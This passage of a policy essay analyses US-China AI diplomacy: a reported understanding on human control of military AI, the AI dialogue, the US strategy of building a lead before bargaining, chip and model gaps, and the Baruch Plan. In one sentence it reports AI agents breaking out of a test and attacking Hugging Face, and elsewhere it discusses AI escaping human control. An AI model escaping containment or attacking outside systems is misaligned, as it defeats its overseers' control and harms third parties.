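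The commander gave the order, so she has complied with a rule that a human must be involved in launching a major operation. But she has broken, perhaps dozens of times, a rule that humans must take part in any military decision an AI makes. She may also have broken a ban on autonomy in major actions, depending on whether "action" means the whole attack or each strike within it.

She would have a reasonable defence, because she chose the area, the time limit and the type of target, and armed forces have for decades used missiles that home in on a radar after launch. But those missiles follow a signal, while the drones have to classify many ambiguous objects when out of contact with anyone who could correct them. If a drone mistakes a nuclear missile unit's vehicle for a radar and hits it, a conventional attack will have struck the enemy's nuclear forces without anyone deciding that it should.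 The Lima sentence would not have forbidden that, since nobody used a nuclear weapon.

The two governments have also defined autonomy differently in the past. A Pentagon directive reissued in 2023 calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The directive doesn't ban such weapons, but requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In a 2018 paper for United Nations talks, China used a much narrower definition that covered only lethal weapons that, among other things, work without human control throughout the task and cannot be stopped once started.

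The swarm is autonomous under the American definition, but it probably would not be under the Chinese one if the commander could call it back. Two officials could therefore agree in good faith to keep AI from being autonomous in major actions and still have different weapons in mind.

"Major" is just as hard to define. A single drone that kills a head of government is a small operation with very large consequences. An AI system could shut down a power grid without any troops being involved. Bessent complained in the same interview about Chinese models being used in cyberattacks, but he is not reported to have said whether a cyberattack could count as a major military action.

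Even a precise rule would be hard to check. A drone that needs its operator's permission to act in peacetime can be switched to act without it in wartime by changing a setting. An inspector who examined the drone in a hangar would learn very little about how an army meant to use it. Records of who approved what could help after an incident, but each side would have to trust that the other had not edited them, and neither has offered to share any.

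The two governments could take easier steps first. They could publish the same sentence, as they did after Lima, and each say how they would classify a few cases like the swarm. Their answers would reveal some military doctrine, which gives both governments a reason to keep them vague. But even if they disagreed, each side would learn which promises not to rely on.

### The dialogue and the channel in early December

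The two governments had promised another session of their AI dialogue for November, and Bessent expected senior officials to meet in Shenzhen, according to 凤凰网's *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题* (2026). A person involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side said that time had been very short in September and that the two countries planned to take up specific problems in November, according to *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post by 玉渊谭天, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster.

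The post said the officials needed to agree on what counts as a major risk and which kinds of model behaviour amount to a serious loss of control. They also had to decide which incidents each government must report, how quickly and with what information, and what would happen if one failed to report. The last item is more demanding than anything Bessent has described in public. The post also called for giving more countries a voice in AI governance.

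As of early December, it is unclear whether the session took place. Neither Xinhua's account of the presidents' meeting nor Bessent's reported remarks from the next day mentions separate talks on AI. On 24 November the Chinese news outlet Caixin published an essay by Gilad Abiri (2026), *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, on what the dialogue should discuss next. A caption beside it still described the session as scheduled for November. The caption is weak evidence, since an editor may have copied it from an older story, but it would be odd to print it five days after a widely known session.

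The governments might also count a conversation in Shenzhen as the session. China's commerce ministry said in September that the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI, and that exchange took place around trade talks. By that standard, an informal discussion of AI between Bessent and a Chinese vice premier might qualify, though it would be a poor substitute for a meeting of people who know how to define a loss of control. No public list of participants shows which kind of meeting, if any, took place.

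There has also been no public sign that the incident channel has opened or that either government has used it. Officials could have opened it quietly, but a working hotline would have been an obvious thing to announce in Shenzhen, and Bessent chose the military understanding instead.

Pre-release testing, the most ambitious subject in his speech, is also missing from Xinhua's account and from Bessent's reported remarks after the meeting. Abiri still presents what developers must do before they release a system as the next topic worth discussing.

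Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Reuters expected them to discuss the unfinished tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce, which expires around 10 January. Bessent said he was approaching the meeting with "a very realistic point of view". Neither government has announced an AI agenda for it. The action plan the two sides agreed to draw up could include AI, and a sentence on military AI in a joint statement from Miami would resolve most of the doubt about what the presidents agreed in Shenzhen.

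### "Nothing to do with competition"

Bessent told CNBC that the understanding had "nothing to do with competition". He seems to have meant mainly that it would last despite the AI race. In the same interview, he said American labs had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. In May, as Lawder reported, he had doubted that the two countries would be talking about AI at all if China were ahead.

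The lead-first strategy depends on the United States being able to use its AI lead as leverage with China. If Bessent is right that competition played no part, the United States did not use its lead to obtain the understanding.

But he has an obvious reason to say so. An agreement on weapons is easier to defend in Washington if it doesn't set the United States back in the race with China, and easier to defend in Beijing if it doesn't look like a concession to a stronger rival. So his remark doesn't rule out that Chinese leaders were worried about American military AI and wanted some assurance. A country that expects its opponent to have better autonomous weapons has good reason to want a human in charge of them.

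But that argument doesn't help the strategy much. The side with the better machines loses more from a rule that slows machines down to human speed. If the United States is ahead in military AI, it would be giving up part of its lead, and China would get the better deal. In practice the United States may lose almost nothing, because the Pentagon already says it wants human judgement over the use of force and the terms are loose enough to permit almost anything.

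A serious rule about military AI would also bear on competition. Speed is one of the main reasons for letting machines make decisions in war, and two armed forces that feared each other's speed would both be tempted to remove the human. A rule strict enough to stop them would change what each side builds. Bessent can keep the understanding separate from the race only while it is too vague to affect either side's plans.

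### What the United States traded for it

China certainly wanted things in November that came from the American lead, such as access to rented American chips.

Washington didn't offer that access in Shenzhen. It restricted the rentals the same week, with no known condition about military AI, and Bessent said afterwards that "the remote access has been curtailed". As in Lima, the United States kept its chip controls separate from talks on human control, and by Bessent's account it still got an agreement.

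The United States appears to have asked for a safety concession this time, which the Trump administration had not clearly done before. The concession, keeping humans in military decisions, would limit how a government uses advanced AI, and Bessent had named human judgement as a subject nine days earlier. There is no report of what the American side proposed, or of Xi asking for anything in return.

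China has not publicly confirmed the concession. It has confirmed only a general statement that Xi was already using in September, and nothing suggests that he would have refused to repeat it to a country with no lead in AI. Two years earlier, he had agreed to human control over nuclear weapons with a US president who offered him no chips. Until the two governments publish matching text and say what it covers, the understanding is at most a risk-reduction measure.

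## Whether a technological lead can buy a safety agreement

Washington has never publicly offered Beijing anything from its AI lead in return for limits on AI, so the lead-first strategy also needs testing as an argument. It depends on five premises:

1. The American lead is large enough to matter in a negotiation.
2. It lets the United States offer or withhold something that China values more than its freedom to build AI as it likes.
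3. The US government will use this leverage to get safety commitments and not something else.
4. Each side can check that the other is keeping the deal, and the deal will survive a shift in power between them.
5. The terms get better for the United States if it waits.

If the last premise alone were false, a deal would still be possible, but Washington would have no reason to race first and negotiate later.

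### How far ahead the United States is

The United States has far more AI computing power than China. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that 72 percent of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts the share that Chinese companies own at just over 5 percent at the end of 2025 and says it has fallen over time.

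The ownership figure leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that smugglers had brought China the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100s by the end of 2025, about a third of its total computing power. (The H100 computes about as fast as the H200.) Including them would raise the Chinese share from 5 percent to roughly 7.5 percent. The gap may still grow. Huawei is already far behind Nvidia, and Epoch AI estimates that by 2028 it could be making only about 1 percent as much computing power as Nvidia if it can't get foreign memory.

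The lead in models is much smaller. Every model to top Epoch AI's index of general ability since 2023 has been American. In April 2026, the US government's testing centre, CAISI, compared the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro with American models. Britain's AI Security Institute tested only hacking ability in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and concentrated on models that anyone can download, the best of which are Chinese.

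| Who measured | What they measured | How far behind |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General ability of Chinese models since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | General ability of DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| UK AISI | Hacking by open models released from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| UK AISI | Hacking by DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, the best open models before July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |

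After the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026, some people concluded that the United States had lost its AI lead. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat the newest public models from Anthropic and OpenAI at front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reported that Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, had written that China had caught up. The article itself put the remaining gap at a couple of weeks.

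Government testers found a much larger gap in hacking. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), they asked K3 to write attacks exploiting 41 known flaws in a part of the Chrome browser. K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, while the most capable American models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models.

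The United States was roughly four to eight months ahead on most measures in the first half of 2026, well short of the 12 to 24 months Anthropic wants. By July it had no lead on some tasks and a large one in the most advanced hacking. That might still be enough for a negotiator, who needs a particular ability that the other side lacks and fears, as Chinese officials seem to have feared Mythos. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) rightly asks which capabilities a country leads on, by how much and for how long.

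The bargaining value of a lead also depends on how large Beijing believes it is. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, reported in October that the best Chinese models were within about 3 percent of their American rivals, the smallest gap on record. A gap of a few percent on a test can hide a big difference on its hardest questions, but an official who accepts that figure won't concede much to close the gap.

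### How copying shrinks the lead

A lead of a few months is surprisingly small for seven times as much computing power. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as two leading Chinese labs, MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai), combined.

Distillation is part of the explanation. A developer sends a stronger model a huge number of questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. The lab that built the stronger model has already paid for the expensive work, including the failed experiments, so the copier pays only for the questions and a comparatively cheap round of training. The copier will struggle to overtake the original this way, but it can follow closely. How closely depends more on how soon it can question each new American model than on how many chips it owns. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train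 Homegrown Rivals* (2026) warned in November that the practice could undercut the chip controls.

American companies have tried to stop distillation. Chhabra told senators that in September 2025 Anthropic barred users in China and companies anywhere that are majority-owned by Chinese entities. These defences may now be working. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Z.ai missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5, its next flagship model, partly because of better safeguards against distillation. The new restrictions on rented chips could delay the model into 2027. Moonshot, which usually leaves six months between major releases, expects a gap of 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing power.

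The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes equally bleak prospects for the Chinese labs. These reports are the best evidence so far that the lead could grow towards the size its supporters want. However, the details about Z.ai and Moonshot come from anonymous sources, and Chinese companies have found ways around earlier restrictions. In the same week, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has a quarter as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as the delayed model. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times its size.

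### What China would want more than a free hand

Even if the lead is big enough, a deal depends on what each government thinks it would gain and lose from one. A small example with invented numbers can show this.

Suppose the limits Washington wants would do China 4 units of harm, counting lost growth, lost military options and the discomfort of hosting foreign inspectors. If the chips on offer are worth 5 to Beijing, it gains 1 from the deal and accepts. But if Chinese officials fear depending on a supplier that has cut them off before, the same chips may be worth only 2 to them. The deal would then leave China 2 worse off, and it would refuse.

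Washington has to do its own sum. Say that keeping the chips back is worth 4 to the United States, and that Chinese limits are worth 6 if China sticks to them. Washington makes the offer. But if American officials see only an even chance that China will comply, they value the limits at 3 and keep the chips. (The two countries' units needn't match, since each government compares only its own gains and losses.)

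| | Chips worth 5 to China | Chips worth 2 to China |
|---|---|---|
| **Limits worth 6 to Washington** | Deal | China refuses |
| **Limits worth 3 to Washington** | No offer | No offer, and China would have refused one |

The American lead is the same in all four cases, but only one ends in a deal. A bigger lead would not reliably help either. It might raise the value of the chips to China from 5 to 7, because China would have fewer good ones of its own. But it might also raise the value to the United States of withholding them from 4 to 7, because American officials would think they were about to win. They would then be giving up 7 to get limits worth 6, so they would make no offer. Trump's reluctance to accept guardrails that might make the United States lose its lead reflects much the same calculation.

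Real values are hard to know, but China's refusal of most H200s suggests that its government puts those chips closer to 2 than to 5. Rented computing power looks more valuable, if losing it would double the time between Moonshot's releases. Foreign memory might be worth even more because Huawei's output depends on it so heavily, but that dependence would also make Washington most reluctant to sell it.

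Washington could make up the difference by offering something besides chips. If it added tariff cuts worth 3 to chips worth 2, China would gain 5 and lose 4 by accepting the limits. The safety agreement would be just as good, but the tariff cuts would have contributed more to it than the AI lead.

Washington could also use threats, such as the throttling of trade that Salib proposes. If a cutoff would leave China worse off by 6 and accepting limits would leave it worse off by 4, China does better to accept the limits. But China would have to believe that Washington would carry out the threat despite retaliation over rare earths, and that it would hold off if China complied. The November restrictions on rented chips don't meet the second requirement, because Washington set no safety condition that China could meet to get them lifted.

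Chinese attitudes to the controls make the calculation harder still. Many Chinese officials and scholars see the controls as evidence of what the United States is really after, rather than as something to bargain over. Amodei, for example, called for a slowdown in September but also asked Washington to crack down on China's use of data centres abroad, which it did two months later (Stan 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). A Chinese reader could easily conclude that the slowdown was meant for China.

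On this view, Washington would have to ease the controls before a serious negotiation to show that it was sincere. Under the lead-first strategy, China makes its concession first and receives the benefits later, so a negotiator who withholds chips until the end may never get to discuss limits. But Beijing has been willing to talk under export controls when it had little to give up. It agreed to the Lima statement, the AI dialogue and the incident channel while the controls were in place.

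### What Washington would spend its leverage on

A president can use chips to bargain for many things besides a safety agreement. In 2025 the Trump administration used technology controls to get rare earths, which American factories, including a car plant in Chicago, needed within weeks. A safety agreement would reduce a danger that might come in a few years, and no factory needs one to keep running. Even an administration that sincerely wants both will choose rare earths over limits on Chinese AI if it must choose and values rare earths slightly more.

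The people with the most influence over the decision mostly want other things too. Nvidia wants to sell chips, China hawks want to withhold them whatever Beijing offers, and trade negotiators want soybean purchases and a tariff settlement. Trading chips for a safety agreement would require an official who prefers that trade to any of these aims and can overrule the others. There is no sign of such a person in the record so far.

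The strategy's ideas reached Trump's circle. *Panda vs. Eagle* (Brakel, 2024) mentions that Trump's daughter Ivanka reshared *Situational Awareness* in September 2024. But the administration has acted on the essay's case for winning the race and shown little interest in its case for making a deal afterwards. This may be the most predictable way for the strategy to fail, because almost any government would want to get ahead but not to give up some of its lead afterwards.

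Supporters can answer that a future president who cared more about safety could use a lead built now. That is true of chips not yet sold, but a seven-month lead in models would not last until 2029 unless American labs continued to advance at full speed.

Washington could also use the lead for safety without negotiating, by having American labs slow down together. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, published on 1 December, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) ask how such a slowdown would change the gap. They separate what Chinese labs can do with their own chips, talent and data from what they get from the United States through means such as distillation, smuggled chips and espionage. If much of Chinese progress comes from copying, an American slowdown would leave less to copy and slow China too, so a seven-month lead might last well over seven months. That supports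 the strategy's claim that a lead gives its holder time to be careful, but it also makes a bargain with Beijing less necessary.

### Checking a deal and keeping it

A limit on computing power would probably be the most practical to check, since chips are physical objects that sit in large buildings and use a lot of electricity. Outsiders already know a fair amount about them. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the capacity of the largest American one. It also found in customs records that China reported $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia reported only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Inspectors could use mismatches like this to look for hidden chips.

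But Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100 equivalents. An inspector who counted every chip in China's declared data centres wouldn't know how many to expect elsewhere. The Chinese government might not know either, since the owners have been hiding the chips from American investigators. A cap would also need regular tightening, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. A quantity of chips that is harmless one year might be enough for a dangerous model a few years later. Amodei pointed to this trend towards efficiency in his ChinaTalk interview, when people were impressed by how cheap DeepSeek's model was.

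Even perfect inspection would leave another problem, which the political scientist James Fearon described in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Because war is costly, two countries should usually be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. One reason they sometimes don't is that they hide information or bluff. Another, now known as the commitment problem, can arise even when both know all the facts. A country that is growing stronger can't credibly promise not to use its future strength to demand more.

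Two countries, North and South, dispute land worth 100 (the numbers are again invented). A war would cost each of them 10. North would have a 70 percent chance of winning a war today, so fighting is worth 70 minus 10, or 60, to it. In five years the odds will have reversed. South could then get 60 by fighting and would accept no less, which would leave North with 40 at most. South would willingly promise today to let North keep 65 for good, and both would be better off than if they fought now. But in five years South would gain by breaking the promise, and North knows this, so it attacks now.

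The lead-first strategy is meant to create such a shift. China would accept limits while the United States pulls further ahead, in return for a promise that a stronger future United States will share the benefits and leave China alone. Beijing could respond without going to war, by refusing the limits while refusal still does it some good. But Brakel thinks that if China and Russia believed the United States was about to gain a decisive military advantage, they would probably take pre-emptive military action.

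Washington faces the problem too. If it delivers chips, China grows stronger, and after a few years China may no longer need the supply that was keeping it to its limits. An American official who expects this will not want to deliver the chips.

The two sides could partly solve this problem by exchanging chips for limits in small instalments, so that neither gains much by cheating on any one of them. Rented computing power would suit this arrangement well, since Washington could switch it off. It would also help if the weaker side could punish a breach. China's hold on rare earths, which American officials are trying hard to break, might make an American promise more believable, because Beijing could retaliate if Washington broke the promise. But the plan weakens this remedy, because a larger American lead would leave China less able to punish a breach.

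### Whether waiting improves the terms

The best argument for waiting is the trend in computing power. If Huawei's output does fall to 1 percent of Nvidia's by 2028, and American officials stop most smuggling and renting, China will need American chips much more than it does now. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028*, published during the Beijing summit, says the main task for the democracies is to avoid squandering this advantage.

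The trend in models was less encouraging, at least until November. By UK AISI's measure, the best open models were closer to the frontier in hacking ability in mid-2026 than in 2025, despite years of chip controls. The institute warned that open models might not match the more recent jumps by Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and K3's results in July suggest that they hadn't.

Coordination may also be harder after one side has raced ahead. Limits would cost companies and investors more as they bet more money on growth. CAISI (2026) records that Z.ai was worth $7 billion when it went public in January 2026 and about $65 billion by mid-July, on revenue of $105 million the year before. A limit that would have affected few people in January could cause heavy losses for many investors by the summer, and American companies have far more money at stake. More capable models also increase the incentive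 to cheat, since a few months of secret progress would bring a bigger advantage.

Years of rivalry also reduce the trust that any agreement would need. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that competition between China and the United States has already held back an international framework for safe AI. It is hard to say by how much, because nobody knows what the two countries would have agreed to otherwise. But an American government that spends several years telling Beijing it means to win can't expect Beijing to treat its later safety proposals as neutral.

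### The case against racing at all

Max Tegmark thinks better terms would not be worth the race needed to get them. In *The Hopium Wars*, his 2024 essay against the entente, he distinguishes an arms race, whose winner ends up better off than the loser, from a "suicide race", in which both sides lose massively if either one finishes. He considers the AI race a suicide race because developers are closer to building systems that match people at essentially every mental task than to knowing how to control them. He argues that if the West races, China almost certainly will too, and both will cut corners on safety.

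Tegmark wants governments to encourage what he calls tool AI, controllable systems that do particular jobs, and to hold back anything more general until its makers can show that it is safe, as regulators do with medicines and nuclear reactors. Each country would adopt such standards for its own protection, as it does with aircraft, and the two powers would later align their rules and press others to follow. No one would have to offer China anything in return for its limits, because Beijing would see that they left it no worse off, or even better off.

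Events have strengthened Tegmark's warning about control. OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face in July, and by September Amodei, whose strategy Tegmark was arguing against, was writing that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since the summer and that developers must slow down. Events have given less support to Tegmark's remedy. It requires both governments to believe that the race is suicidal, or at least that their own companies can't be trusted to manage the danger, because a government that thinks it can control what it builds will still be tempted to build it. Trump has said he doesn't want guardrails, and Xi has praised human control without offering a limit.

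The disagreement depends largely on how likely people think it is that advanced AI will escape human control, and that a Chinese victory would entrench dictatorship for generations. People who think AI is likely to escape control will reject a race even if China might win it, while those who think control is achievable and fear lasting dictatorship may accept some risk to prevent a Chinese victory. Neither probability is known, and the two camps could agree on every fact about chips and summits and still disagree about the strategy.

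Brakel, policy director at the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded, makes a more diplomatic case. In September 2024 he conceded that cooperation would be foolish if China meant to race ahead regardless, and he named two influential Chinese figures who opposed restraint. But he thought the cautious side was winning in Beijing. Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, had warned that reckless AI development could threaten humanity, and so had Xue Lan, who chairs the state's expert committee on AI governance. In June 2024 Xi sent Yao a letter praising his work. Brakel wanted Western governments to strengthen the cautious side by keeping China in technical meetings where politics mattered less.

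Brakel pointed to two opportunities, a San Francisco meeting of government AI safety institutes in November 2024 and the Paris AI summit in February 2025. China was not a member of the network that met in San Francisco. It signed the closing declaration in Paris, but the United States refused to. So the United States has not properly tried Brakel's approach either. The Lima statement and the incident channel suggest that China will agree to some things without getting anything in return, but both required it to give up very little, and an inspected limit on training would be a much harder test of its goodwill.

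### The atomic monopoly of 1946

The United States once had a far greater lead in atomic weapons than any it has in AI, and tried to use it to get an agreement. In June 1946, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, President Truman's delegate, Bernard Baruch, presented an American plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. An international authority would own or manage all dangerous atomic work, from uranium mining onward, and would inspect the rest. No great power could veto the punishment of a country that broke the rules. Once the controls were working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

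Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Countries would first ban the bomb and destroy their stocks within three months, and the details of control would follow. Each government asked the other to take the greater risk first. The commission approved the American plan at the end of December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not take effect without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

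This is a difficult case for the lead-first strategy because Washington did much of what the strategy recommends. It had a monopoly, asked for strict limits with inspections, and offered to share the peaceful uses of the technology. Fearon's problem explains much of the failure. Stalin would have had to open his country to inspectors and give up his bomb project while relying on the Americans to disarm later. Waiting didn't help Washington either, because the main agreements between the two countries, from the partial test ban of 1963 to the first limits on missiles in 1972, came after the Soviet Union had a large arsenal.

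The nuclear case differs from AI in important ways. The American monopoly was less overwhelming than it sounds, since the United States had only about nine bombs in mid-1946. Stalin had spies inside the American project, so he had reason to expect to catch up soon. Distillation may give Chinese labs similar hopes. Baruch asked for much more than an AI agreement would need to, including international ownership of a whole industry and an end to the veto. Historians still debate whether either government wanted the plan to succeed.

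An AI deal looks easier than the nuclear one in some ways, since Washington can sell chips in batches but could hardly have handed over atomic bombs a few at a time. It looks harder in others, since software is more difficult to monitor than uranium mines and enrichment plants. The Baruch Plan's failure is good evidence that a monopoly doesn't produce an agreement by itself, but a more modest request with a better initial offer might have gone further.

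### What evidence could count against the strategy

Defenders of the strategy reply that none of the failures since 2024 tests it, because the United States has not yet had a decisive lead. This is fair on their own terms, since they called for a lead of at least a year and the United States has had well under that.

But supporters of the strategy could use this reply to excuse any failure. If talks failed with a seven-month lead, they could say the United States needed 12 months, and then 24 if talks failed again at 12. To be testable, the strategy must specify how large a lead Washington needs before it makes an offer, what it should offer, and when it should have that lead. The strategy's main texts specify at most the size of the lead.

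Three results would count against the strategy. If the United States keeps its controls tight through 2027, including those on rented chips, and Chinese models are no further behind by the end of that year, then export controls probably can't produce the lead the strategy requires. The delays at Z.ai and Moonshot will soon give a first indication. If the lead does reach 12 months and Washington still offers nothing, the weak point is the assumption that a government will use its lead to bargain for safety. If Washington does make a specific offer with that lead, including inspections and a believable way of keeping its own promises, a Chinese refusal would be strong evidence against the whole idea.

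Critics should accept a test too. If China agreed, in exchange for American chips, to inspected limits it had previously rejected, Tegmark and Brakel would have to concede that pressure had achieved something goodwill had not.

Washington could start testing whether its lead can secure a safety agreement before that lead is decisive. It could offer a few of the licences that overseas data centres will need by mid-February 2027, on the condition that the Chinese labs renting the chips let outside experts test their most capable models before release. This would be the first time anyone had asked China what it would want in exchange for a safety commitment. Beijing might well refuse, but its refusal of one small offer wouldn't settle what it would do when much further behind.
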